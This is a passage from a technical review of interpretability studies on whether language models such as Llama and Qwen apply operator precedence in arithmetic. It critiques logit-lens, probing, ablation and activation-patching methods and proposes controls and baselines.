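Some matches are also coincidences. In 2,082 of the 8,547 prompts in the full dataset (24%), the intermediate result equals one of the printed operands. In 3 + 4 × 1, for example, it is 4, so a lens that finds 4 may have found the operand. In about 8% of the full dataset, including some of the same prompts, the intermediate result equals the final answer, as in (3 + 4) × 1. The lens is bound to find it there, because the model answered all 4,401 prompts correctly. Both shares could be higher among the 4,401 prompts if multiplying by 1 makes an expression easier for the model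 to solve.

The results on the other 1,602 prompts have several possible explanations. The model may have computed the intermediate result but stored it in a form that the lens can't decode, or at a position that the experimenters didn't check. The intermediate result may have ranked second at every layer. Or the model may have reached the answer without forming an intermediate result, by recalling the answer or by combining all three operands at once.

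These 1,602 prompts also outnumber the 1,197 in the dataset that have the form of 3 + 4 × 5, the one template that tests precedence. The study doesn't break its results down by template, so the lens could have almost never found the product (20 in this example) in those prompts and still produced this total.

### Counting the wrong partial result

The test still needs a control that measures how often the wrong partial result appears. For 3 + 4 × 5, the experimenter would apply the same rule to look for 7, at the same position and over the same layers. If the correct partial result (here 20) reaches the top in 60% of prompts and the wrong one in 5%, the model is probably multiplying first. If they appear about equally often, the model may be combining neighbouring numbers whether or not it needs the result, or the lens may be picking up numbers that are common in short sums.

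This comparison requires the correct partial result, the wrong partial result and the final answer to differ from one another and from the operands. Of the 729 expressions of the form $a + b \times c$ with digits from 1 to 9, 528 meet this condition, including 3 + 4 × 5. The same digits can be used in $(a + b) \times c$, which swaps the correct and wrong partial results, so in (3 + 4) × 5 the correct one is 7 and the wrong one is 20. If a model follows evaluation order, adding the brackets should reverse the outcome of the comparison.

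*Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (Russin, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) included a related control in its study of two small transformers trained on mathematics questions. These models read the question with an encoder that has no causal mask, so the vector at an operator can depend on the whole expression. For pairs of problems with the same form, the study compared the distance between the vectors at an operator with the difference between the results of that operation. The correlation was 0.31 for both models. It fell to 0.12 and 0.17 when the study instead used the result of a different operator in the same problem.

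The evidence was weaker for the unbracketed expression $x_1 + x_2 \times x_3$ in Russin and colleagues' test set. The vectors at × had correlations of 0.13 and 0.25 with the product, compared with 0.48 and 0.61 for the first × in $(x_1 \times x_2)/(x_3 \times x_4)$. The drop may not be about precedence, because they kept final answers at or below 20, which limits the products in the unbracketed expression to a narrower range. The matched correlations are also ambiguous, because a vector at + that held separate copies of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would tend to be closer to vectors with similar sums, even if the model never added the two numbers. Linear probes for intermediate results have the same problem.

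### Why a high R² is weak evidence

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the intermediate result from the vectors at each layer, in case the model computed it without the lens finding it. They measured the fit with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true intermediate result in prompt $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average result. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. They report high values from just after layer 0 and conclude that the model's activations linearly encode intermediate calculations.

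The early layer is a reason for suspicion. The paper doesn't specify which position the probe reads. If it reads the vector at "=", then before attention that vector is the same in every prompt with the same tokenisation, and no probe can do better than guess the average. Attention in layer 0 then adds information about the earlier digits, so a jump in $R^2$ there could mean only that the vector now contains information about the operands, not that the model has computed a partial result.

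Other studies show that operands are easy to decode. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2025), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave sums of two numbers to two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B. Linear probes predicted the size of each input number well from the first layer onwards, and in the 7B LLaMA-2 model they did so at every later position. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, reports that a standard probe identifies both operands of a bare addition with 96% to 100% accuracy.

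A probe that can read the operands can predict much of their product without any multiplication by the model. Take one fixed template, such as $a + b \times c$, and suppose $b$ and $c$ are independent and equally likely to be any digit from 1 to 9. Each has mean $\mu = 5$ and variance $\sigma^2 = (9^2 - 1)/12 = 20/3$. Writing $b = 5 + u$ and $c = 5 + v$ gives

$$bc = 25 + 5u + 5v + uv$$

The first three terms are a linear function of the operands, $5b + 5c - 25$. The last term, $uv$, is uncorrelated with both $u$ and $v$, because $E[uv \cdot u] = E[u^2]\,E[v] = 0$ and the same holds for $v$. No linear function of $b$ and $c$ can therefore predict any of it. The variances of the two parts add up:

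$$\operatorname{Var}(bc) = \underbrace{2\mu^2\sigma^2}_{\text{linear part}} + \underbrace{\sigma^4}_{uv}$$

The share that the operands explain is

$$R^2 = \frac{2\mu^2}{2\mu^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{50}{50 + 20/3} = \frac{15}{17} \approx 88\%$$

For a sum, $R^2$ is 100%, because $b + c$ is already linear.

The linear formula is exact for 4 × 5, since 5 × 4 + 5 × 5 − 25 = 20. It is wrong towards the extremes, giving 65 for 9 × 9 and −15 for 1 × 1. A formula with an $R^2$ of 0.88 can thus still be far off on individual products.

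Other results also show that a probe with a high $R^2$ can still predict numbers inaccurately. The probes Zhu and colleagues trained had high $R^2$ values but came within 1% of the true input number less than half the time. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), linear probes did poorly at predicting the exact number a model was about to write, while logistic and neural-network probes reached about 92% accuracy in the top layers.

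The 15/17 figure applies to one template with multiplication, but the study mixed six templates and four operators. The study's whole-number rules also make some operands depend on others. As with the precedence probe, the published result needs a baseline, here a regression on the operands, operators and brackets, fitted to the same prompts.

### Predicting what the operands alone can't

A better target for the probe is the part of the product that the operands don't explain:

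$$uv = (b - 5)(c - 5)$$

This target is 0 for 4 × 5, 16 for 9 × 9 and −16 for 1 × 9. It is useful even if the model doesn't store digits along a line. Suppose the model represents each digit with its own direction, so that the probe can compute any function $f(b) + g(c)$. For any $f$, $E[uv\,f(b)] = E[u\,f(b)]\,E[v] = 0$, and the same holds for $g(c)$. A probe that can read only the separate operands therefore scores zero on this target, apart from chance.

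The test set should contain pairs of digits that were not in the training data. There are only 81 pairs, so a probe with 3,073 parameters might otherwise memorise their products.

Sums need a different target because they have no non-linear part. Merin uses remainders, such as $(a + b) \bmod 5$, and compares the probe with a second probe trained on a separate yes-or-no code for every digit. Merin calls the second probe's accuracy the copy ceiling because it is the best a probe could do if the vector held only copies of the inputs.

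Beating the copy ceiling shows that the model has combined the operands, but not necessarily that it has calculated the result in question. Merin tests for this by changing the operation. One set of problems requires $a + b$, and an otherwise identical set requires $a - b$. After removing the variation that the copied digits explain, Merin compares how much of the remaining variation each result explains. The sum should explain more in the first set, and the difference should explain more in the second. The equivalent test for precedence adds brackets. The product 20 should explain more of the remaining variation than the sum 7 in 3 + 4 × 5, and less in (3 + 4) × 5.

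A probe can also recover the intermediate result from the final answer. In 3 + 4 × 5, the 20 equals 23 − 3. Once the vector at "=" contains the answer and the first operand, a linear probe can subtract one from the other, even if the model reached 23 without forming 20. The probe is stronger evidence that the model formed 20 if it succeeds several layers before the answer becomes decodable. Merin encountered this problem in Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times. On word problems that required $a + b - c$, the vector just before the answer's last digit contained a small signal for $a + b$ that changed with the operation, but the signal was indistinguishable from the answer with $c$ added back.

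The same study shows that a probe can predict a partial result from a vector that doesn't affect the model's answer. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B problems that required computing $b = d_1 \pm d_2$ and then $a = k \pm b$ without writing out any steps. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted $b$ with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value, but the model's answer didn't depend on the vector at that position. Merin then replaced the vectors at all five positions between the equation for $b$ and the token before the answer. The answer changed to what a carried value of $b$ would predict in at most 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the vectors at an operand's own token produced that change in 88% to 90% of pairs. The model apparently didn't compute $b$ at its equation and then carry just that value forward to the answer.

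### How Qwen2.5-14B handles bracketed expressions

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, traced the calculation from the operands to the answer in expressions with two or more operators. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers, and repeated parts of the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B. Operands, intermediate results and final results ranged from 0 to 999. They prompted the models to give only the answer.

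They began by estimating which connections inside the model matter. An edge in their analysis is a path from the output of one attention head or MLP block to the input of another, at a particular token position. The direct way to measure an edge's importance is to replace what it carries with the corresponding vector from a prompt with a different operand or operator, then see how much the output changes. Doing this for every edge would take far too many runs, so they approximated the effect using gradients:

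$$s = (z' - z) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla L\!\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $z$ is the vector from the original prompt, $z'$ is the vector from the altered one, and $L$ measures the change in the model's output. The sum averages the gradient over $m$ steps between the two prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be zero even when the full replacement has a large effect. A circuit made of the top 1% of edges recovered 85% of the full model's performance on average.

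At the operand positions, only the first 30 layers affected the output. At the last token, the MLP blocks in layers 31 to 37 accounted for most of the effect. Li and colleagues divided the important attention heads into two groups by where they send information. Early heads, all before layer 28, move information within the expression. One links brackets to operators, another links operators to operands in multiplications, and a third brings information about the operator to the second operand. Late heads, mostly in layers 23 to 37, carry information about the operands to the last token. Knocking out the early heads made the operands themselves harder to read from the model's vectors.

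Expressions with addition or subtraction shared many heads, while multiplication and division each had a largely separate set. If heads were organised by precedence rank, we would expect multiplication and division to share heads too. Their separation isn't strong evidence against a representation of rank, though, because most of these heads may have more to do with calculating than with deciding what to calculate first.

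To see which numbers the vectors held, Li and colleagues used *Patchscopes* (2024), a framework for interpreting a vector by moving it into another run of a model. The experimenter copies the vector from a chosen position and layer in a source prompt and inserts it at a chosen position and layer in a target prompt. The model then continues from that layer and produces an output. The logit lens is a special case in which the vector goes straight to the end of the model.

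In one example, the source prompt was "3 + (6 − 2) =" and the target was "0 + (0 − 0) =". The researchers replaced the vector at the target's equals sign with one from the source. They counted the intermediate result as resolved if the model then answered 4, and the final result as resolved if it answered 7. The target contains only zeros, so neither number can come from its own operands. However, the layers after the replacement still run, so they could compute 4 from a vector holding 6 and −2. A resolved result therefore shows that the remaining layers can produce the number from the vector, but not that the vector already contains it.

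Patchscopes recovered the operands at their own positions, but the intermediate and final results only at the last token, starting around layer 31. The model seems to gather the operands at the last token and do the arithmetic there, rather than evaluating the bracketed expression at the closing bracket and passing the result along.

### Three patterns of intermediate results

Li and colleagues sorted all 32 bracketed expressions with two operators into three types, based on how often they could resolve the intermediate result at each layer. In type 1, the rate rises and then falls while the rate for the final result keeps rising, which is what step-by-step calculation should look like. In type 2, the intermediate result rises together with the final one. In type 3, it hardly changes. The four bracketed versions of this report's usual examples cover all three:

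| Expression | Type | Intermediate result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + (4 × 5) | 1 | Rises, then falls |
| (3 × 4) + 5 | 1 | Rises, then falls |
| 3 × (4 + 5) | 2 | Rises with the final result |
| (3 + 4) × 5 | 3 | Hardly changes |

The table might suggest that the model calculates in steps when the brackets agree with precedence but not when they override it. The full list supports a simpler explanation. Sorting the 32 expressions by the operation that comes last gives a fairly regular pattern:

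| Last operation | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| − | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| × | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| ÷ | 1 | 6 | 1 |

In most Type 1 expressions, the last step is an addition. Type 1 includes $(a + b) + c$ and $a + (b - c)$, where both operators have the same precedence. Perhaps an intermediate result is easiest to detect when the last step only adds to it.

The target prompt in the example also ends with an addition, which could have made such results easier to recover. But Li and colleagues found consistent trends with the logit lens, which doesn't use a target prompt. They also found similar trends when they repeated the Patchscopes analysis on Gemma 2 9B.

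All the expressions in this list have brackets, even $(a \times b) + c$, where they are redundant. Because the brackets always specify which operation goes first, the results concern evaluation order and can't show whether the model would apply precedence without brackets. The list doesn't compare $a + b \times c$ with $a + (b \times c)$. If the bare expression followed the same type 1 pattern, with the product as the intermediate result, that would be fairly good evidence that the model multiplies first.

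### Knocking out the heads behind each result

Li and colleagues also tested whether the final result depends on the intermediate ones. They used $(X_1 - X_2) + (X_3 - X_4)$, which has two intermediate results, and left out multiplication and division because the model did worse on longer expressions with those operators. The intermediate results mostly became readable around the MLP block in layer 33, and the final result from layer 36 onwards. For each of these two blocks, they found the 16 or 32 attention heads that mattered most to it, replaced those heads' outputs with ones from a prompt with different contents, and applied Patchscopes again.

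In this table, the percentages are resolution rates, and the numbers in brackets are the average layers where each result first became readable:

| Heads knocked out | $X_1 - X_2$ | $X_3 - X_4$ | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% (32.1) | 36% (32.1) | 81% (35.7) |
| Top 16 for layer 33 | 35% (33.6) | 33% (33.4) | 27% (36.4) |
| Top 32 for layer 33 | 27% (34.7) | 21% (34.7) | 26% (36.0) |
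| Top 16 for layer 36 | 50% (32.4) | 44% (32.9) | 26% (35.7) |
| Top 32 for layer 36 | 47% (32.9) | 42% (32.9) | 21% (35.0) |

Knocking out the heads for layer 33 reduced the rates for both the intermediate and final results, while knocking out those for layer 36 reduced only the rate for the final result. This fits a model that forms the two differences first and then adds them. The edge scores also fit, since the MLP block in layer 33 was the most important positive input to the one in layer 36.

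The final result fell to between 21% and 27% in every row of the table, so its fall alone doesn't single out the heads for layer 33. Those heads might also supply operands that later layers use directly. The table doesn't include a comparison with 16 randomly chosen late heads, which would help show how much damage any knockout of this size causes.

The heads' attention patterns complicate the account further. The two most important heads for layer 33 attend from the last token to $X_2$ and $X_4$, while the two most important for layer 36 attend to $X_1$ and $X_3$. If layer 33 computes $X_1 - X_2$, it must get $X_1$ from somewhere else, perhaps weaker heads or information that early heads added at $X_2$.

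Without any knockout, Patchscopes recovered the final result in 81% of cases but $X_3 - X_4$ in only 36%. The model may have computed the missing intermediate results in a form that Patchscopes couldn't recover, or it may not always have needed them. The logit lens results in the Llama study are ambiguous in the same way.

### The division of work between attention and MLP blocks

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues found that the intermediate result first reached the top rank only after an MLP block, never after attention. They conclude that the MLP produces the result. Attention must still have brought the operands, or something computed from them, to the position being read. Their ablation experiments also suggest that attention plays a role, since they found fewer intermediate results with the lens when they removed the output of certain attention layers.

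Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, saw a similar division of work in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022. They asked it to add or subtract two numbers, with prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", and applied the logit lens to the residual stream at the last token, after attention and after the MLP in each of the 44 layers.

The model answered 79% of additions with larger numbers correctly. On these additions, the first operand became the top token after some attention block in 49% of questions, and the second in 45%. Neither operand reached the top predictions after an MLP block. The plus sign appeared after attention in layer 37, with an average probability of 0.99. Readings after the MLP blocks moved gradually towards the correct sum from about layer 35, but the sum became the top token only in the last layer. With smaller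 numbers, the correct sum emerged as early as layer 26.

The weaker GPT-2 XL, which got at most 8% of any question set right, showed no such division of work. Its readings after attention and after the MLP were similar, and both included operands. The two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't establish that dividing the work causes better answers.

Some apparent intermediate results in the Llama study could be copied operands, such as the 4 in 3 + 4 × 1, if attention brings operands to the last token, where they briefly rank first. In GPT-NeoX-20B, however, such copies appeared after attention blocks and not after MLP blocks. If Llama behaves the same way, copying explains few of the 2,799 detections, because they all came after an MLP.

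Baeumel and colleagues also tried expressions with three operands, such as 75 + 16 − 48. GPT-NeoX-20B got no more than 12% of any set right, and in 62% of cases at most one operand reached the top rank after attention. They suggest that the model fails because too little of the input reaches the last token. These expressions couldn't have tested precedence, since + and − have equal precedence, and the model got too few right for us to learn from it how a successful model keeps two operations in order.

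## Changing the representation to see whether the answer changes

Probes, projections and the logit lens can't show whether the model's answer depends on what they find. Testing that requires an intervention, and Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues tried two. They switched off attention one layer at a time, and they exchanged parts of the vectors at the two operator tokens.

### Switching off attention

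The first experiment set the output of one layer's attention block to zero before the model added it to the residual stream, changing nothing else. The intact model answers all the prompts correctly, so any error comes from the change. The model got 95.7% of the prompts wrong without attention in layer 0, 42.2% without it in layer 1, 21.1% without it in layer 5 and 24.2% without it in layer 7. Removing attention from a layer after 19 made little difference.

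The model clearly needs attention in layer 0, but that doesn't mean layer 0 holds precedence. A count of the prompts suggests that the damage extends well beyond precedence. If the model only forgot precedence and read from left to right, its answer would change on 945 prompts in the dataset. Even if all 945 were among the 4,401 that the model got right, it would go wrong on only 21.5% of those. A model that added before it multiplied could go wrong only on the 2,854 prompts without brackets, which is at most 64.8% of the 4,401. Both figures are far below 95.7%.

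Zeroing a layer is also a drastic change, because an attention block rarely outputs zero in a normal run. Every later layer then receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. Zeroing the embedding table would presumably ruin nearly every answer too, but that wouldn't show that the table determines the order of operations.

The kind of error matters more than the number. As with the intact model, answering 35 to 3 + 4 × 5 would suggest a precedence error, and answering 22 or 24 would suggest an arithmetic error. After an ablation, though, the model may also produce a word or a punctuation mark because it no longer treats the prompt as a sum. Removing a layer that matters only for precedence should also leave the answers to 3 + (4 × 5) and (3 + 4) × 5 unchanged. The paper reports only error rates. The rate for layer 5 is just under the 21.5% ceiling, so a loss of precedence could in principle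 explain all of the errors, but only if nearly all 945 prompts passed the original filter and the model then got them wrong after the ablation.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues say in the text that ablations at layers 5, 11 and 19 most reduced the intermediate results found with the logit lens, but in the caption to the relevant figure they name layers 9, 13 and 19. Even a consistent list would be hard to interpret, because an ablation that breaks the whole calculation also removes the intermediate result.

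### Replacing early vectors with averages

The choice of replacement turns out to matter a great deal. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues asked how long a model can wait before its tokens exchange information about a particular sum. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 32 layers, on prompts with operands from 0 to 100. Instead of zeroing a vector, they replaced it with an average over prompts of the same form:

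$$\tilde{x}_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_t^{(L)} \mid \text{the token at } t\,\right]$$

Here $x_t^{(L)}$ is the vector at position $t$ after the first $L$ layers. In 42 + 20 + 15, for example, the vector at 20 becomes its average over sums whose second number is 20 and whose first number varies. The average keeps what these prompts have in common, such as 20 being the second number, and loses the information about 42.

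When they averaged over the first 15 layers (0 to 14), Llama-3-8B still answered nearly all A + B + C prompts correctly. They then also restricted attention so that only the last token could attend to other tokens in layers 15 and 16, and no token could from layer 17 onwards. The exception was the marker that opens the text, which all tokens could still attend to because blocking it severely reduced accuracy. The table shows the full model's accuracy and the share of its correct answers that the reduced model also got right, which the paper calls faithfulness.

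| Task | Llama-3-8B: accuracy | Faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |

The one failure is on A − B + C, where the full Llama-3-8B also does badly. This is the form in which doing the addition first gives the wrong result, so it would be useful to know how many of the wrong answers equal A − (B + C). Mamidanna and colleagues suggest only that the model may solve these problems inconsistently.

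Four cruder replacements over the same layers produced no correct answers. In one of them, each token could attend only to itself and the opening marker, which is fairly close to switching off attention. The averages probably work because they preserve general information about the kind of prompt. Much of the damage from zeroing layer 0 in Llama 3.2-3B may come from losing that information, although the models and tasks differ.

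Even within *All for One*, the two ways of testing a layer can give conflicting results. Cutting the last token off from the operands and operators in layer 13 of Llama-3-8B hurt the model's performance on A − B − C. Yet the reduced model, in which layer 13 passes on no information about the other operands, kept 99.5% of the correct answers on that task.

If Llama handles 3 + 4 × 5 in a similar way, it brings the numbers together at the last token about halfway through its layers and works out the answer there. But the three-operand tasks contained only + and −, so none required the model to rank one operator above another. The study tested two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, only on two-operand tasks because they did too poorly on three operands.

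A less obvious limitation is that the averages kept the operators fixed. The average for A + B − C came only from other prompts of that form, so the averaged vector at the minus sign can still contain the information that a plus sign came before it. The average at the last position keeps more, since both operators and the third operand are held constant. If early layers worked out an evaluation order from the operators, that order would be the same in every prompt in the average, so averaging would not remove it.

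To remove it, the experimenter would vary the operators too. For 3 + 4 × 5, they would replace the vector at × with an average over prompts that have × in that position and any operator before it. They would replace the vector at 5 with an average over prompts that have 5 in that position and any operator before it, and the vector at "=" with an average over all numbers and operators. If the model still outputs 23 after 15 layers of this averaging, structural information doesn't need to pass between tokens in those layers. If it outputs 23 with fixed operators but 35 with varied ones, the early layers normally supply something the model needs to get the order right. This is a real possibility, because Li and colleagues found early attention heads that link operators and brackets to operands.

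### The partial embedding swap

In their second intervention, which they call partial embedding swap, Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues tried to change the order of operations without changing the text. For "3 + 4 * 5 =", it works as follows.

1. Run the model normally and record the logit of 35, the left-to-right answer.
2. Take the vectors at "+" and "*" in layer 0 and exchange their first coordinates, leaving the other 3,071 in place. Let the run continue, and record how much the logit of 35 changes. Then start afresh and do the same for each of the other coordinates.
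3. Rank the coordinates by how much each one raised the logit of 35.
4. Swap the top coordinate, then the top two together, then the top three, and so on, until 35 becomes the model's answer.

They report changing which token had the highest logit "in multiple instances" and illustrate the method with 2 + 3 × 3 and 4 + 8 ÷ 4. They don't report how many prompts they tried, how often the method worked, or how many coordinates it usually took. They also don't make clear whether the new top answer was always the intended one.

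The paper's main text gives the target as 35, but the algorithm in the appendix gives it as the precedence-consistent answer, which is 23. The appendix probably swaps the two labels, because the model already answers 23 and a search for that answer would have nothing to change.

The paper also doesn't make clear whether the swap in layer 0 happens before or after attention. Before attention, the vector at each operator is just that token's embedding. Swapping all 3,072 coordinates therefore produces exactly the vectors of the prompt "3 * 4 + 5 =", and the model has to give the same answer as it does for that prompt, which should be 17. A partial swap mixes coordinates from the two prompts. After attention, the vector at × also contains information about the 4. A swap would then move some of that information to the +, which comes before the 4 and normally can't receive it because of the causal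 mask.

A swap before attention can be seen as a form of activation patching, in which an experimenter copies vectors from one run of a model into another. Here the experimenter copies only selected coordinates from the run on 3 × 4 + 5 into the run on 3 + 4 × 5. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that patching individual neurons is a special case of patching a subspace, with the neurons as its axes. The partial swap therefore has the known problems of subspace patching.

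### Four possible answers

Suppose an operator's vector stores the operation to perform separately from its precedence. A swap can exchange the operation, the precedence, both or neither, and each case would lead to a different answer.

| What the swap exchanges | 3 + 4 × 5 | 2 + 3 × 3 | 4 + 8 ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| The ranks only, so the grouping changes | 35 | 15 | 3 |
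| The operations only, so the old grouping stays | 27 | 12 | 1/3 |
| Both, so the operators trade places | 17 | 9 | 4.5 |

An answer of 17 would show only that the model reads the operators from these vectors, which was never in doubt.

The third row suggests another test with the same method. The experimenter can leave the selected coordinates alone and swap all the others. If the selected coordinates hold the ranks, the first operator should then multiply but keep its low rank, and the second should add but keep its high rank, so the model would compute 3 × (4 + 5) = 27. If swapping the selected coordinates produces 35 and swapping the others produces 27, the results would be much harder to explain without precedence.

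Both of the paper's examples are awkward for this purpose. In 2 + 3 × 3, swapping the operators gives 9, which is also the intermediate result, so an answer of 9 could mean that the operators were swapped or that the model stopped after the multiplication. In 4 + 8 ÷ 4, swapping the operators gives 4.5, which isn't a single token and begins with the same digit as an operand. With 3 + 4 × 5, the four predicted answers differ from each other, from the operands and from all the possible partial results.

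*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) scores patches in a similar way. It pairs tasks that share one step and differ in the other, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into either Spanish or German. After each patch, it measures the effect on the answer for every combination of input and task, including the source problem's answer. Measuring the source's answer helps catch patches that only appear to succeed. A patch from "plus 10, times 2" into "plus 100, times 2" mainly made the source problem's answer more likely, so the copied vectors may have contained that answer.

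### Coordinates chosen for their effect

The swap uses coordinates chosen for raising the logit of 35 individually, so it's no surprise that swapping them together raises it too. Suppose the 3,072 individual effects were noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and that they added up. The total for 100 coordinates chosen at random would typically be within about $10s$ of zero, while the total for the 100 highest-ranked ones would be about $220s$. The same search would also find coordinates that raise the logit of any other number.

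Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, analyse this problem in general. They prove that when an experimenter splits a vector into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. Coordinates are orthogonal, so if $C_e$ is the effect of swapping coordinate $e$ before attention, then

$$\sum_{e=1}^{3072} C_e \approx C_{\text{all}}$$

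Swapping a selected set of coordinates can have a larger effect than swapping all of them only if the remaining coordinates have an opposing effect. A method that selects for large effects will find such a set whether or not the set isolates a meaningful variable.

Tanyel and Ayvaz saw this happen with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen answer. In one task, Llama 3.2-3B had to link cities to languages. At the last vector before the output, patching a single trained direction had a larger effect than patching the whole vector on all 100 test pairs. When they trained DAS to match the whole vector's effect, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend patching the whole vector as a reference, because that involves no selection.

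In the precedence study, the reference is the full swap, which should give 17. A partial swap that gives 35 therefore favours 35 over 17 more than the full swap does. This is consistent with the precedence hypothesis, which also predicts that swapping the remaining coordinates would change 35 to 17. But selection could produce the same result, so an answer of 35 alone isn't enough evidence for the hypothesis.

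An easy first control is to repeat the search with arbitrary targets, such as 34 and 41. If reaching 41 takes about as many coordinates as reaching 35, the method can produce whatever number the experimenter chooses. The control needs many targets, because some numbers start with higher logits and are easier to turn into the model's top answer.

The next control is to swap random sets of coordinates of the same size as the selected set. Swapping coordinates on which the two embeddings barely differ has almost no effect, so each random set should match the selected one in the total difference it exchanges. This control shows whether the particular coordinates matter, but the comparison unfairly favors the selected set until the experimenter tests it on new prompts.

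Testing on new prompts is therefore the most important control. The vectors at + and × before attention are the same in identically tokenised prompts, so the coordinates that hold precedence should be too. Swapping a set chosen on 3 + 4 × 5 should change the answer to 2 + 6 × 3 from 20 to 24. If the swap instead makes the model more likely to answer 35, which is (3 + 4) × 5, the set has nothing to do with grouping. The swap should also leave the answers to (3 + 4) × 5 and 3 + (4 × 5) unchanged, since brackets determine the order of operations there.

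A failed swap would be weak evidence against precedence, because the model may not store rank in a few individual coordinates. If rank is spread across all of them, swapping coordinates can exchange the ranks only by exchanging the operators' entire representations. Patching along arbitrary directions avoids this restriction, but it gives the experimenter even more chances to find an effect just by trying many options.

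### The dispute over subspace patching

To patch a single direction, given by a vector $v$ of length 1, the experimenter replaces only the component of the recipient's vector along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{recipient}} + \left(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{recipient}}\right) v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Its smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. The network turns $x$ into the vector $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so only the third carries the input through.

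If the recipient's input is 3 and the source's is 5, patching the third number changes the output from 3 to 5, as it should. But patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes $(3, 0, 3)$ into $(4, 1, 3)$, and the output is again $2 \times 1 + 3 = 5$. The first number differs between the two inputs but is disconnected from the output. Because the direction combines it with the second number, which is normally dormant, patching also changes the second number from 0 to 1, and that changes the output.

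Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence with whichever of two names had appeared only once. The researchers tried to patch the information about which name came first. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, so 100% means no preference remained.

| Part of layer 8 | Patch along the trained direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Patch everything there |
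|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the direction's effect depends on a component that the MLP's output weights ignore, and patching the entire MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and looking for evidence beyond the change in the output.

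In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that good explanations also fail the test for a disconnected part. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third number carries the input. Yet when Wu and colleagues remove the part of that direction that the output weights map to zero, only 20% of the effect remains.

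That figure comes from leaving the shortened vector as it is. If the experimenter rescales it to length 1, the patch recovers the full effect. But rescaling also recovers the full effect for the illusory direction, because in a network with a single output, only one direction affects that output. In this example, the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one, whether or not the vector is rescaled.

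Wu and colleagues also doubt that the GPT-2 case matters much, since the MLP patch made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time. They point out that a percentage based on logits can be large even when the answer hardly ever changes. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that shifts the preference by half is significant even if it can't flip the answer alone. For precedence, it makes sense to report both how often the answer becomes 35 and how far the logits move.

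In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The most useful objection here in Wu and colleagues' reply is that such training may only produce a direction that returns the source's answer. They call for many training examples and separate test examples. Makelov and colleagues did test on new names and sentences in the GPT-2 name task. The partial embedding swap acts on the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues advise, but its coordinates are chosen for a single prompt and its success is reported on that same prompt, which is the design Wu and colleagues criticise.

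It is still uncertain how often patches take abnormal routes in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every normal prompt they tested. They then trained DAS on these models to switch the pronoun between "he" and "she". For the three types of pathway that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on a hidden pathway. So an optimised patch tends to use such a route if there is one. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their usual range. The highest figure for an unmodified model was about 30%, for Qwen2.5-7B on one grammar task, but in that test they had barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

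Liu and Chen also tested ways of detecting the problem. Measuring the distance between the patched vector and its nearest natural neighbour helped little. They had more success limiting each later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then checking whether the patched answer survived. For a patch that produces 35, those runs could include (3 + 4) × 5 and 30 + 5. This check is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination of values is abnormal.

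### A patch between expressions with different numbers

A stronger test of evaluation order uses different numbers in the source and the recipient. The recipient is 3 + 4 × 5 and the source is (6 + 2) × 7, which equals 56. The experimenter copies only the subspace that supposedly holds the order of operations. Both expressions have + before ×, so exchanging the operators can't explain a new answer.

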